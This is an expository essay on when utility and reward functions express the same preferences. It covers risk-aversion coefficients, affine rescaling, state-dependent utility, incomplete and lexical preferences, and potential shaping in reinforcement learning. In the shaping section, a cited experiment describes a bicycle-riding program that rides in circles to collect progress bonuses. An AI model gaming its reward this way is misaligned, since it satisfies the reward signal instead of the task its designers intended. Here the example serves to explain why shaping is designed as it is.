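The slope of ln x is 1/x and its rate of change is −1/x², so the coefficient is 1/x. For 2 ln x + 5, both quantities double, so the coefficient is still 1/x. For √x, it is 1/(2x), half as large. A coin toss to win or lose £10 has a variance of 100, so at a wealth of £100 the formula gives a premium of about 50p for both logarithmic functions and 25p for the square root. The exact premiums are less than a penny higher. Given a choice between having £99.60 for sure and facing the toss with £100, an agent with either logarithmic function would take the £99.60, while an agent with the square-root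 function would take the toss.

The numerator alone would mislead us. At £100, u″ is −0.0001 for ln x, −0.0002 for 2 ln x + 5 and −0.00025 for √x. It differs between ln x and 2 ln x + 5, which express the same preferences, and it is largest in size for √x, whose agent minds the gamble least. Crawford (1991) points out in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion* that this is why u″ by itself can't be tied closely to behaviour. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Attitudes Towards Risk* accordingly describes dividing by u′ as a normalisation.

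Replacing u with au + b can also help catch misprints in formulas. A summary of Pratt's paper, *[Paper Note] Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (2024), at one point gives the coefficient of risk aversion as −u″/u, with u instead of u′ in the denominator. That can't be right, because adding a constant to u would change the coefficient without changing the preferences.

The coefficient also determines the utility function except for a and b. It equals minus the derivative of ln u′, so integrating its negative and taking the exponential gives u′, and integrating u′ gives u. The arbitrary constant from the first integration becomes a, a positive multiplier of u, and the constant from the second is b, which is added to u. If the coefficient is 1/x, for example, u′ is a/x and u is a·ln x + b. Two functions with the same coefficient at every level of wealth therefore express the same preferences.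 The range of wealth must be unbroken, because a gap would allow different constants on each side.

Two utility functions can have the same coefficient at one level of wealth and still express different preferences. The function −e^(−0.01x) has a coefficient of 0.01 everywhere, the same as ln x at £100. At £50 the coefficient of ln x is 0.02, so an agent with logarithmic utility would pay about £1 to avoid the £10 coin toss, while an agent with the exponential function would still pay about 50p.

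Pratt's theorem, which Crawford proves in his notes, also covers gambles of any size. An agent's certainty equivalent for a gamble is the sure sum that it finds as good as the gamble. One agent's coefficient is at least as high as another's at every level of wealth if and only if its certainty equivalent is no higher for any gamble. So two agents have equal coefficients at every level of wealth if and only if they have equal certainty equivalents for every gamble. In many pairs, neither agent's coefficient is at least as high as the other's at every level of wealth. For example, the agent with logarithmic utility is more risk averse than the exponential one below £100 and less risk averse above it.

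Choosing £25 and £400 as reference outcomes shows the link with the rescaling test. The logarithm of 100 is halfway between those of 25 and 400, so the logarithmic function gives £100 a rescaled utility of 0.5. The square roots of 25, 100 and 400 are 5, 10 and 20, so the square-root function gives £100 a rescaled utility of one third. If the choice is between £100 and a gamble with a 40% chance of £400 and £25 otherwise, the agent with the square-root function takes the gamble and the agent with the logarithmic function takes the £100.

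The coefficient does depend on the unit of money. At £100 the coefficient of ln x is 0.01, but if we count in pence it is 0.0001. Multiplying by wealth removes this dependence and gives the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for ln x and one half for √x in any currency. Economists often use functions of the form x^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), whose relative risk aversion is ρ everywhere. The formula is undefined at ρ = 1, where MIT OpenCourseWare substitutes ln x without explaining why. The substitution works because adding a constant b doesn't change the preferences. At a wealth of 100 and ρ = 0.999, the formula gives about 1,004.6, while ln 100 is about 4.605. Subtracting the constant 1/(1 − ρ), which is 1,000 here, leaves 4.616, and the result approaches ln 100 as ρ approaches 1.

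Comparing two people's risk-aversion coefficients can show whether they have the same preferences even when outcomes have no natural unit. In *A Conceptual Foundation for the Theory of Risk Aversion*, Yonatan Aumann (2016) imagines someone who prefers an office at 40°F for sure to an even chance of 30°F or 60°F. The gamble averages 45°F, so she seems to dislike risk, though Aumann doubts that the Fahrenheit scale should decide the matter. He has a good point about how risk averse she is, but it doesn't affect whether two people have the same preferences over temperatures. If we relabel the temperatures in any smooth way that keeps them in order, both people's coefficients at each temperature are multiplied by the same factor and shifted by the same amount, so equal coefficients remain equal.

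### When the utilities are estimates

In practice we have to estimate utilities, and two estimates will almost never match exactly after rescaling, even if the preferences are the same. It is better to use all the outcomes to find the a and b that bring a·u + b closest to the second function, because if we relied on two reference outcomes, an error in either one would distort every other number. The usual method is least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps (residuals) between the second function's numbers and the fitted ones.

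Suppose w is an estimate of the agent's utilities after some change. The best fit to w is about 0.96·u + 11.9, which is 11.9 too high for A, 19.5 too low for B, 0.6 too low for C and 8.3 too high for D. Whether this shows a change in preferences depends on how accurate the estimates are. If each of w's utilities has a standard error of 3 points, measurement error is very unlikely to produce a gap of almost 20 points. If the standard error is 20 points, gaps of this size are to be expected, and we can't tell from the data whether the preferences changed.

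The best way to measure the error is to estimate the same agent's utilities twice when nothing has happened in between. The residuals from comparing the two estimates show how much misfit noise alone produces. Using many more than four outcomes also helps, because choosing a and b to fit the data can always hide part of the misfit. If u is noisy as well, ordinary least squares underestimates a, and one needs a method that allows for errors in both functions. If the fitted a is clearly negative, the preferences have broadly reversed, however small the residuals are.

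The correlation between two utility functions equals 1 when one is a positive affine transformation of the other, and it doesn't change when we rescale either function with a positive a. But a correlation near 1 doesn't show that two functions express the same preferences, because the agents can still make very different choices. For example, the correlation between u and w is 0.95, although the two agents choose differently between B and any gamble that gives D with a probability between 40% and 70%.

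Adding a disastrous fifth outcome, E, with a utility of −1,000 under both functions raises the correlation to 0.9997, because almost all the variation in the utilities now comes from the distance between E and the other outcomes. The agents still disagree about exactly the same gambles between A and D. A high correlation over a list that includes a few catastrophes is mainly evidence that both agents want to avoid catastrophes.

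### How large a difference is

If two utility functions match after rescaling with one pair of reference outcomes, they match with every other pair that is not tied, because one function is then a positive affine transformation of the other. If they don't match, the size of the mismatch depends on the reference pair. With A and D as references, B's rescaled utility is 0.4 under u and 0.7 under w, a difference of 0.3. With E and D as references, it is 0.945 under u and 0.973 under w, a difference of less than 0.03.

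Which utilities appear to have changed depends on which two outcomes set the scale. With A and D as the reference outcomes, B appears to rise a lot and C a little. With A and B instead, B's rescaled utility is always 1, while C falls from 1.75 to 1.14 and D from 2.5 to 1.43. Both descriptions fit the same change in preferences, so the claim that an agent "now values B more" is incomplete without the outcomes B is measured against.

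One way to avoid this problem is to measure differences by choices. For example, we can measure the percentage of possible gambles between A and D for which two agents disagree about whether to choose B instead. That percentage doesn't depend on the scale of either utility function. Somebody still has to decide which gambles to count, and weighting all probabilities equally would be a poor choice if the agent will face only small chances of D. But people can argue openly for their choice of gambles, since it depends on which situations matter.

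### Which numerical claims are meaningful

In measurement theory, a statement is meaningful if replacing a scale with another acceptable one never changes whether it is true, according to a 1979 definition by Roberts that Open Measure's *Meaningful Statement using Scales (Dictionary Entry)* reproduces. A meaningful statement can still be false. For example, someone who claims to be twice as tall as the Obelisk of Theodosius in Istanbul, which is about 20 metres high, is wrong in both metres and feet. According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), the psychologist S. S. Stevens likewise argued that researchers should use only statistics that stay the same when one acceptable scale replaces another.

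Applying a positive affine transformation to a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function doesn't change the preferences it expresses. Since u and v express the same preferences, we can test whether a claim depends on the choice of utility function by evaluating it with both.

| Claim | With u | With v |
|---|---|---|
| A has a negative utility | False: 0 | True: −3 |
| C has more than twice the utility of B | False: 70 and 40 | True: 11 and 5 |
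| No utility differs from w's by more than 50 | True: the largest gap is 30 | False: the largest gap is 83 |
| The gap from B to D is twice the gap from B to C | True: 60 and 30 | True: 12 and 6 |
| B is as good as a 40% chance of D, otherwise A | True: 40 and 40 | True: 5 and 5 |

A claim that is true in one column and false in the other is meaningless. A claim that is true in both could still be false on a third scale, so two matching columns don't prove that it is meaningful. But the last two claims hold for every a and b, because b cancels out of each gap and a multiplies both sides.

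The sign and size of a single utility level depend on the choice of zero and unit, which is easy to forget. *Pinpointing Utility*, another forum post, sets the zero at a normal day and then considers moving it to a day on which one turns into a whale, which gives a normal day a utility of −400. An imaginary critic objects that ordinary life is now a source of huge disutility, and the post replies that nobody experiences a utility.

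Raw distances between lists of utilities can be misleading. The Euclidean distance from u is about 32 for w and 108 for v. By this measure, v is more than three times as far from u as w is, even though v expresses the same preferences as u and w does not. Rescaling both functions before measuring the distance removes this error, but the result still depends on the reference outcomes.

Adding up different people's utilities raises a similar problem. Suppose a committee of two must choose between B and C. Choosing C rather than B raises the first member's utility by 30, measured by u, and lowers the second member's by 20, so the total is higher for C. If we measure the first member's utility by v instead, her gain is only 6, so the total is higher for B, even though neither member's preferences have changed. Adding a constant to one member's utilities would not change which total is higher,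 because it would change both totals equally. The sum is meaningful only if both members' utilities have a common unit, which their preferences over lotteries do not determine.

Even without such a unit, we can say a good deal about how to divide risk between people. A division is efficient if no other would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. MIT OpenCourseWare shows that, for people who dislike risk, every efficient division maximises a weighted sum of their utilities for some set of weights. Different weights give different divisions. But suppose each person's Arrow–Pratt coefficient is the same at every level of wealth, say 0.01 for one and 0.03 for the other. Then in every efficient division, each person's share of the risky assets is proportional to one divided by their coefficient, so the first person holds 75% of each asset and the second holds 25%. These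 shares don't depend on a or b, because the coefficients don't. The weights affect only a fixed payment between the two people, which determines who is richer.

### The value that one thing adds to another

Requiring that a claim stay true under rescaling can also rule out some candidate definitions. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) asks how to measure the value of one thing given another, such as the value of taking a pill given that one has a headache. Let M be the utility of having a headache, and J the utility of having a headache and taking the pill. One could subtract M from J, divide J by M, or combine them in some other way.

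Suppose the utility with the pill, J, is 30 and the utility without it, M, is 10. The difference is 20, and the ratio is 3, which suggests the pill makes things three times as good. If we multiply both utilities by 0.2 and subtract 3, J becomes 3 and M becomes −1. The difference is now 4, which is 0.2 times the old difference, as expected after a change of unit. But the ratio is now −3, which makes a useful pill seem harmful.

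Vassend proves that under certain conditions only subtraction works. The added value must depend only on J and M, through some function f that rises with J. Replacing J and M by a·J + b and a·M + b must multiply the result by a:

f(a·J + b, a·M + b) = a·f(J, M)

The proof first sets a = 1 and b = −M. This gives f(J, M) = f(J − M, 0), so only the difference between J and M matters. Multiplying that difference by any positive a must also multiply f by a. So f must equal the difference times one positive constant for gains and times a possibly different positive constant for losses. Vassend also assumes that f is differentiable when J and M are both 0. Its graph therefore has no kink there, so the two constants must be equal. This constant only sets the unit, so we can make it 1.

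Only the last assumption, the ban on kinks, excludes a rule that measures gains by subtraction but counts every loss double. If J is 5 and M is 10, this rule gives −10. After the same rescaling, J is −2 and M is −1, and the rule gives −2, which is 0.2 times −10, so it passes the rescaling requirement. Invariance therefore rules out division but doesn't settle whether losses should count for more than gains. Vassend also cites a separate defence of subtraction by the philosopher Richard Bradley, who uses a money pump argument to show that it is the only correct definition.

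## When choices leave more than the zero point and the unit open

The rescaling test works if an agent's preferences determine its utility function except for the zero point and the unit. That requires enough choices between lotteries, probabilities that the agent accepts as given, and preferences that satisfy all four axioms. If any of these is missing, two utility functions can fail the test and still fit all of the agent's choices.

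### Too few choices

Choices between sure outcomes reveal only an order, so even a long record of them cannot establish cardinal sameness.

Each choice between lotteries rules out some of the utility functions that fit the agent's ranking of the outcomes. Suppose A has utility 0 and D has utility 100, and every gamble on D gives A if it doesn't give D. If the agent prefers B to a 25% chance of D, but prefers a 50% chance of D to B, then B's utility is between 25 and 50. If it also prefers C to a 50% chance of D, but prefers a 75% chance of D to C, then C's utility is between 50 and 75. These four choices don't settle whether the step from B to C is larger than the step from A to B. Utilities of 26 for B and 74 for C fit the choices and make the step from B to C almost twice as large as the step from A to B. Utilities of 49 and 51 also fit, but make it only a small fraction as large.

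A choice can also link two utilities without narrowing the interval for either. If the agent prefers a coin toss between B and C to a coin toss between A and D, the utilities of B and C must add up to more than 100. This excludes half of the remaining pairs, such as 30 for B and 60 for C, but B could still be anywhere between 25 and 50, and C anywhere between 50 and 75.

To find out whether preferences have changed, we should therefore check whether a single utility function fits all the early and late choices, instead of comparing intervals one outcome at a time. Suppose the agent at first prefers the toss between B and C to the toss between A and D. Later it prefers a 45% chance of D to B, and a 50% chance of D to C. Its preferences have changed, even though nobody asked it the same question twice. The later choices put B below 45 and C below 50, so the two utilities add up to less than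 95, but the earlier choice requires a sum above 100. Each choice is a linear inequality in the utilities, so a computer can easily check long lists of them. If some function does fit all the choices, either the preferences stayed the same or they changed in a way these choices don't reveal.

### When a changed belief looks like a changed value

A bet on tomorrow's weather isn't a lottery in the sense used so far, because the probability of rain isn't given. Savage's 1954 theory describes a bet by the outcome it gives in each possible state of the world, such as rain or no rain. It derives both the agent's probabilities and the agent's utilities from the agent's preferences between bets. The standard uniqueness result is that preferences satisfying Savage's axioms fix the probabilities completely and the utility function up to a positive affine transformation.

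As Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains, this holds only if we assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Suppose Ann thinks rain is as likely as not, but values money twice as much if it rains, because her market stall earns little on wet days. Ben thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather and values money equally in both. For small sums we can treat utility as proportional to money. A bet that pays £x if it rains and £y if it doesn't is then worth

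Ann: ½·2x + ½·y = x + ½y

Ben: ⅔·x + ⅓·y = ⅔·(x + ½y)

Ben's number is always two thirds of Ann's, so they rank all such bets in the same order. For example, both would rather have £60 if it rains than £100 if it stays dry.

The same trick works for any probabilities. If p is the probability of a state and q is any other positive number we would like to use instead, we can multiply the utilities in that state by p/q, and the product stays the same:

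p·u = q·(p/q)·u

So choices between bets fix only the product of a state's probability and an outcome's utility in that state. We can multiply all these products by the same positive number, and add a different constant in each state, without changing any choice. For lotteries, b had to be the same for every outcome. Here the constant can vary by state because a bet always gives exactly one outcome in each state, so adding 10 to every product for rain raises every bet's expected utility by 10.

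Suppose Ann gives rain even odds and values money equally in both kinds of weather. She will start to bet like Ben if either a forecast persuades her that rain is twice as likely as dry weather, or her stall has a bad season and a pound becomes worth twice as much to her on wet days. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same to her in every state will conclude in both cases that her beliefs changed.

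Checking that she obeys Savage's axioms doesn't help, because she obeys them in both cases. Baccelli gives an example, adapted from Schervish and colleagues, in which the probability depends on the currency. Suppose a blue token will be worth one red token if some event happens and two if it doesn't. Someone who values red tokens in proportion to their number is indifferent between getting one red token if the event happens and getting one if it doesn't. She is therefore also indifferent between getting two blue tokens if the event happens and getting one if it doesn't. These choices imply that her probability for the event is one half if a red token has the same value to her whether or not the event happens, but one third if a blue token does.

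Including the weather in the outcome, so that "£10 on a wet day" and "£10 on a dry day" are different outcomes, creates a problem in Savage's theory. The theory requires preferences between bets that attach any outcome to any state, including a bet that gives "£10 on a wet day" if the day is dry.

### Attempts to separate beliefs from values

Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, accepted that choices leave the probabilities open when utility depends on the event. They gave axioms for that case and an economic reason for selecting one probability distribution as the agent's own. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* takes a related approach and adds a second set of preferences, over lotteries whose prizes are combinations of a state and an outcome. For example, we could ask Ann and Ben to imagine that rain has a 50% chance and to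 say whether they would rather get £10 if it rains or if it doesn't. Ann would rather get it if it rains, and Ben would be indifferent. Once we know how much money is worth to each of them in each state, we can work out their probabilities from their ordinary bets.

The two sets of preferences must agree about outcomes within any one state, or we could learn nothing about the real bets from the answers about imaginary lotteries. Karni uses similar consistency axioms in *On the Representation of Beliefs by Probabilities* (2003) and calls the preferences over hypothetical lotteries "introspective". The name fits because nobody can run a lottery that decides whether it rains. The method works, but it has to rely on what people report about imaginary choices, which many economists wanted to avoid.

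Jacques Drèze proposed in 1961 to use cases in which the agent can influence which state occurs. Consider a student who can bet on whether she will pass an exam and studies harder if she has bet on passing. Suppose we can represent her choices by giving her an 80% chance of passing when she holds that bet and a 50% chance otherwise, with money worth the same to her either way. Could other probabilities fit equally well? We would have to multiply her chances of passing by some number a and her chances of failing by some number b, and divide the utilities in those two states by a and b to compensate. The new probabilities must add up to 1 in both situations:

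0.8a + 0.2b = 1

0.5a + 0.5b = 1

The only solution is a = b = 1, so only the original probabilities fit. If she could not influence her chances, we would have only one equation and infinitely many solutions. For example, if her original chance of passing were 1/2, a = 2/3 and b = 4/3 would give a chance of 1/3 instead.

Baccelli proves a general version of this result. The probabilities are fixed if the agent's options produce as many linearly independent lists of probabilities as there are states. Lists are linearly independent if none is a weighted sum of the others. The proof assumes that influencing the states is no burden to the agent, or the same burden whatever it does, which is hard to believe of a student who has to revise. It also assumes that the value of money in a state doesn't depend on which bet the agent holds.

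The algebra requires only that the agent evaluate different options with different probabilities, for any reason. Baccelli points out that agents also do this under most rivals to expected utility theory. For example, an agent might have several probability estimates and judge each option by the estimate least favourable to it. Under the same assumptions, its choices can sometimes reveal those estimates even if it has no influence over the states. But if an expected utility maximiser has no such influence, we cannot use its choices to separate its beliefs from its values.

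The simplest remedy when comparing utility functions is to use coins, dice or other chance events that the agent doesn't care about in themselves. Ramsey called such events "ethically neutral". Baccelli rightly objects that betting behaviour alone can't show that an event is neutral, but assuming neutrality is much safer for a die than for the weather.

### Propositions instead of gambles

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids impossible bets by doing without gambles altogether. Its preferences are between propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends", and the agent keeps its actual beliefs about how the world works. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains that the utility of the swim is the average of its utility with cramp and its utility without, weighted by how likely each is given that the swim takes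 place. If A and B cannot both be true, the utility of "A or B" is

U(A or B) = (P(A)·U(A) + P(B)·U(B)) / (P(A) + P(B))

The agent never has to consider a swim with an arbitrary 30% chance of cramp. This makes the theory more realistic, but it also leaves fewer preferences from which to work out the utilities.

Suppose someone is going on holiday and the weather will be stormy, cloudy or sunny. The table shows two sets of probabilities and utilities. For "storm or cloud" in the first set, for example, the formula gives (¼·(−1) + ½·0)/¾ = −⅓.

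| Proposition | Probability 1 | Utility 1 | Probability 2 | Utility 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −3 |
| Storm or cloud | 3/4 | −1/3 | 5/8 | −3/5 |
| Cloud | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Storm or sun | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cloud or sun | 3/4 | 1/3 | 7/8 | 3/7 |
| Sun | 1/4 | 1 | 3/8 | 1 |

Both sets rank the propositions in the same order, including the tie in the middle. But cloud is halfway from storm to sun in the first set and three quarters of the way in the second. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the two sets would represent different preferences, because the traveller would swap a cloudy holiday for a 60% chance of sun and a 40% chance of a storm under the first set but not the second. In Jeffrey's theory, nobody can offer that lottery, which is why Stefánsson and Bradley add propositions about chances to the theory in *What is Risk Aversion?* (2016).

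The mathematician Ethan Bolker, whose work on the subject began with *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966), proved exactly how much remains open. Let V(A) be the product P(A)·U(A), and let T be a proposition that is true whatever happens. Bolker's theorem assumes that every proposition in the ranking can be divided into more specific ones, as the swim divides into a swim with cramp and a swim without. Then P′ and V′ represent the same preferences as P and V if and only if

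V′ = aV + bP and P′ = cV + dP

for some numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions. They are that ad − bc is positive, that cV(T) + d = 1, and that cV(A) + dP(A) is positive for every proposition A in the ranking. These conditions keep the preferences in the same order, make the new probabilities add up to 1, and keep them positive. Dividing V′ by P′ gives the new utility:

U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d)

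Mathematicians call this a fractional linear transformation. In the holiday example, a = 1.5, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1.

If c is zero, d must be 1, so the utility becomes aU + b, a positive affine transformation, and the probabilities don't change. Broome notes that this is the only possibility if utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because any other value of c would make cU + d negative somewhere. If there is a limit in even one direction, c can take other values too. It is hard to tell from an agent's preferences whether both limits are absent. Jeffrey gave a necessary and sufficient condition, but Broome finds it intuitively opaque.

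The rescaling test therefore needs three reference propositions in this theory. Two reference outcomes are enough to determine a positive affine transformation, which has two free numbers, but the wider family has three. We also have to check that the probabilities have changed to match the utilities. If we kept the second set of utilities for storm, cloud and sun but went back to the first set of probabilities, "storm or sun" would have a utility of −1 and would no longer be as good as cloud.

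### Preferences with gaps

An agent that violates completeness cannot compare some pairs of lotteries, which is different from being indifferent between them. If we slightly improved either lottery in such a pair, an indifferent agent would choose the improved one, but an agent that cannot compare them may still be unable to choose.

A set of utility functions can represent such preferences. The agent finds L at least as good as M exactly when L's expected utility is at least as high as M's under every function in the set. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that such a set exists if the preferences satisfy the other standard axioms and the outcomes form a compact metric space. Any finite list of outcomes qualifies, and so does the set of all sums of money from £0 to £1,000.

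Suppose the set contains u and w from the rescaling test, which give B utilities of 40 and 70. The agent prefers B to a 35% chance of D and prefers a 75% chance of D to B, because u and w agree about both. But it has no preference between B and a 55% chance of D, and still has none if the chance rises to 56%. If forced to choose, it might take B on Monday and the gamble on Tuesday. An observer who assumed that the agent's preferences were complete would think they had changed overnight.

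A set of utility functions generates further functions when we multiply its members by nonnegative numbers, add the results together, add any constant, and include the limits of functions made this way. Two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same functions. For example, the average of u and w gives utilities of 0, 55, 75 and 100. Adding it to the set leaves the preferences unchanged, because a lottery that is at least as good as another under both u and w is also at least as good under their average. So we can't test whether two sets represent the same preferences by pairing up their functions and rescaling each pair. A set containing only u generates the functions a·u + b, with a positive or zero, which gives the ordinary result for every agent that is not indifferent between everything.

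But replacing w with the average changes the preferences. The average can be made from u and w, but getting w back requires subtracting u from twice the average, and the procedure doesn't allow subtraction. An agent with u and the average would prefer a 60% chance of D to B, since 60 is more than both 40 and 55, while the agent with u and w would still have no preference between them.

Gaps in an agent's preferences look like gaps in our data, since in both cases we can only say that B's utility lies within some range. Asking the agent more questions will narrow the range if we lack data, but not if the agent has no preference.

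### Lexical priorities

People who would not accept even the smallest added risk of death for money have lexical preferences. They compare options first by the chance of survival and consider money only to break ties, just as we alphabetize words by their second letters only when their first letters match. Such preferences violate continuity.

Suppose a person with lexical preferences prefers living with £10 to living with no prize, but prefers living with no prize to any gamble between £10 and death, however small the risk of death. No expected utility function can represent her preferences. Living with no prize would need a utility at least as high as p·u(£10) + (1 − p)·u(death) for every probability p of getting the £10 below 1. As p approaches 1, this expression approaches u(£10), so living with no prize would need a utility at least as high as living with £10, which contradicts her preference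 for the £10.

No real-valued function can represent her preferences between lotteries, even one that doesn't use the averaging formula. For each chance of survival s, there is one lottery that pays nothing if she survives and another that pays £10. The function must give the £10 lottery the higher number, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. Gaps for different values of s can't overlap, because every lottery with a higher chance of survival ranks above every lottery with a lower one. Each gap would therefore contain a different fraction, so there would be at least as many fractions as values of s between 0 and 1. This is impossible, because only the fractions can be put in a numbered list.

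An ordered list of utility functions can represent her preferences. Melvin Hausner and others developed this approach in the early 1950s. The first function, u₁, assigns 0 to death and 1 to both other outcomes. The second, u₂, assigns 0 to death and to living with no prize, and 1 to living with £10. She chooses the lottery with the higher expected value of u₁ and uses u₂ only to break ties.

The first function is fixed up to a positive affine transformation. If u₂ is not itself just a rescaling of u₁, we can replace it by

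a·u₂ + b + k·u₁

where a is positive and k can be any number at all. Adding a multiple of u₁ makes no difference because u₂ matters only when the two lotteries have the same expected value of u₁. For example, subtracting 5·u₁ changes u₂ from 0, 0 and 1 to 0, −5 and −4. The second function now ranks death highest, but the person's preferences are exactly the same. Comparing the second functions on their own would be badly misleading.

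Stefánsson's example of people who cross a road to pick up a £10 note suggests that few people have lexical preferences, and no realistic experiment could show that anyone does. Suppose that any two options on offer either have the same chance of death or differ by at least one in a million, and that the most anyone can win is £10. An ordinary expected utility maximiser who assigns 0 to living with no prize, 1 to living with £10 and −10 million to death will always make the same choices as the lexical agent. To tell them apart, one would have to offer the £10 with a risk of death below about one in ten million, which only the expected utility maximiser would accept.

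## Which changes to a reward function leave preferences unchanged

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function gives a number for each step the program takes, not for a whole outcome, so it can change in more ways than a utility function can without changing the preferences it expresses. An agent's preferences over lotteries may determine the utility of every course of events, apart from the choice of zero and unit, but many different sequences of rewards add up to the same utility.

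### From rewards to utilities

A delivery robot starts at its dock. It can switch itself off there, which ends the task and earns a reward of 1 for saving battery power, or it can go out into the corridor for a reward of 0. If the kitchen door is open, the robot goes in, also for 0, and then delivers a parcel, which earns 12 and ends the task. If the door is locked, it switches off in the corridor for a reward of 0.

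A trajectory is a complete course of events, from the starting state to the end of the task, or for ever if the task has no end. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted at a fixed rate γ:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

If γ is ½, the delivery has a return of 0 + ½·0 + ¼·12 = 3. Switching off at the dock has a return of 1, and finding the door locked has a return of 0.

The robot tries to maximise its expected return, so its outcomes are trajectories and its utility function u is the return. Staying at the dock is as good as a gamble with a one-third chance of a delivery and a two-thirds chance of a locked door. The robot therefore sets out if the door is open more than a third of the time.

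The discount rate has to stay fixed when we compare reward functions. If γ were ¼ instead of ½, the delivery's return would be only 0.75, and the robot would never leave its dock even though the rewards were unchanged.

### Grouping reward functions by what they determine

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) developed a general way to determine which changes to a reward function are harmless. They choose something that can be worked out from a reward function, such as the best way to act or a ranking of trajectories, and group together the reward functions that give the same result. A change is harmless for that purpose if it always keeps a reward function in its group.

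If a program learns a reward function from a person's choices, no amount of data can separate two functions that predict the same choices. This matters only if the two functions would give different results in whatever the program uses them for. Any change to a reward function that preserves one thing also preserves everything that can be worked out from it. For example, an agent's preferences over lotteries determine which behaviour is best for it, so a change that preserves all those preferences also preserves the best behaviour.

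For preferences over lotteries of trajectories, Skalse and colleagues proved that a change is harmless exactly when it combines the following:

- multiplying every reward by the same positive number;
- potential shaping, with the same potential in every starting state;
- any change at all to the rewards for steps that the agent can never reach.

By von Neumann and Morgenstern's uniqueness theorem, two return functions express the same preferences exactly when one equals a·G + b, where G is the other and a > 0. Multiplying every reward by a multiplies every return by a. Apart from changes to rewards on steps that can't be reached, potential shaping is the only change to the rewards that adds the same b to every return.

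### Potential shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. We give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which must be zero once the task has ended. When the agent moves from s to s′ by taking action a, its new reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose we give the dock a potential of 2, the corridor 6 and the kitchen 8.

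| Step | Old reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock to off | 1 | ½·0 − 2 = −2 | −1 |
| Dock to corridor | 0 | ½·6 − 2 = 1 | 1 |
| Corridor to off | 0 | ½·0 − 6 = −6 | −6 |
| Corridor to kitchen | 0 | ½·8 − 6 = −2 | −2 |
| Kitchen to delivered | 12 | ½·0 − 8 = −8 | 4 |

The new rewards lower all three returns by exactly 2. The return is now 1 + ½·(−2) + ¼·4 = 1 for a delivery, −1 for staying at the dock, and 1 + ½·(−6) = −2 for finding the door locked. Staying is therefore still as good as a one-third chance of a delivery, even though switching off at the dock now has a negative reward and the delivery itself earns a third of what it did.

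To see why this always happens, we add up the changes along a trajectory that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and every later potential, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the task has ended, Φ(sₙ) is zero. If it never ends and there are finitely many states, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero as n grows. Either way, the return changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

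To prove that no other change works, we reason in the opposite direction, from the change in returns to the potentials. Suppose we know only the old and new rewards and that every return has fallen by 2. When the robot reaches the corridor, it has collected 0 under the old rewards and 1 under the new ones. To offset that gain of 1 and still lower the whole return by 2, the return from the corridor onwards must fall by 3 after discounting, or 6 counted from the corridor, whether or not the door is open. So the corridor's potential is 6, and we can recover a potential for every reachable state in the same way. The reward for a step is the return from the state where it begins minus γ times the return from the state where it ends, so these potentials determine how every reward has changed.

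Shaping can change preferences when there is more than one starting state. Suppose the robot sometimes starts in the corridor. Before the shaping, a delivery from there has a return of ½·12 = 6, which is better than the 3 for a delivery from the dock. After the shaping, the returns are 6 − 6 = 0 from the corridor and 3 − 2 = 1 from the dock, so the robot now prefers to start at the dock. This is why Skalse and colleagues require all starting states to have the same potential.

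The requirement is unnecessary if we compare only lotteries that give each starting state the same probability, as Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) do in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. Any potential then changes both expected returns by the same amount. If the starting probabilities differ, they prove that some potential can reverse the preference. An agent usually cannot choose where it starts, so unequal potentials across starting states won't affect what it does. They can still change which starting state it would prefer, which for many purposes is a change in its preferences.

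Ng, Harada and Russell were studying how agents learn from rewards, not comparing preferences. An agent that gets a reward only at the end learns slowly, so programmers often add small rewards for progress. These can backfire. Klassen's (2016) slides on their 1999 paper describe an earlier experiment in which a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle. It got a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

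In Klassen's simplified version, each step has a reward of −1, and each step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. Going one step forward and one step back therefore gives a total reward of 1, and the bicycle can repeat this for ever. If the bonuses are differences in potential, the step back also has a penalty of 3. The total for the round trip is then −2, the same as with no bonuses.

### Adding a constant to every step

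In a task that never ends, we can also add the same constant c to the reward for every step. Every return then rises by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

which is 10 if c is 1 and γ is 0.9. This is potential shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state.

If the task can end, adding c to every reward shifts the return by an amount that depends on how long the task lasts. A trajectory of n steps gains c·(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), or n·c if there is no discounting. Potential shaping doesn't cover this case because the potential must be zero when the task ends.

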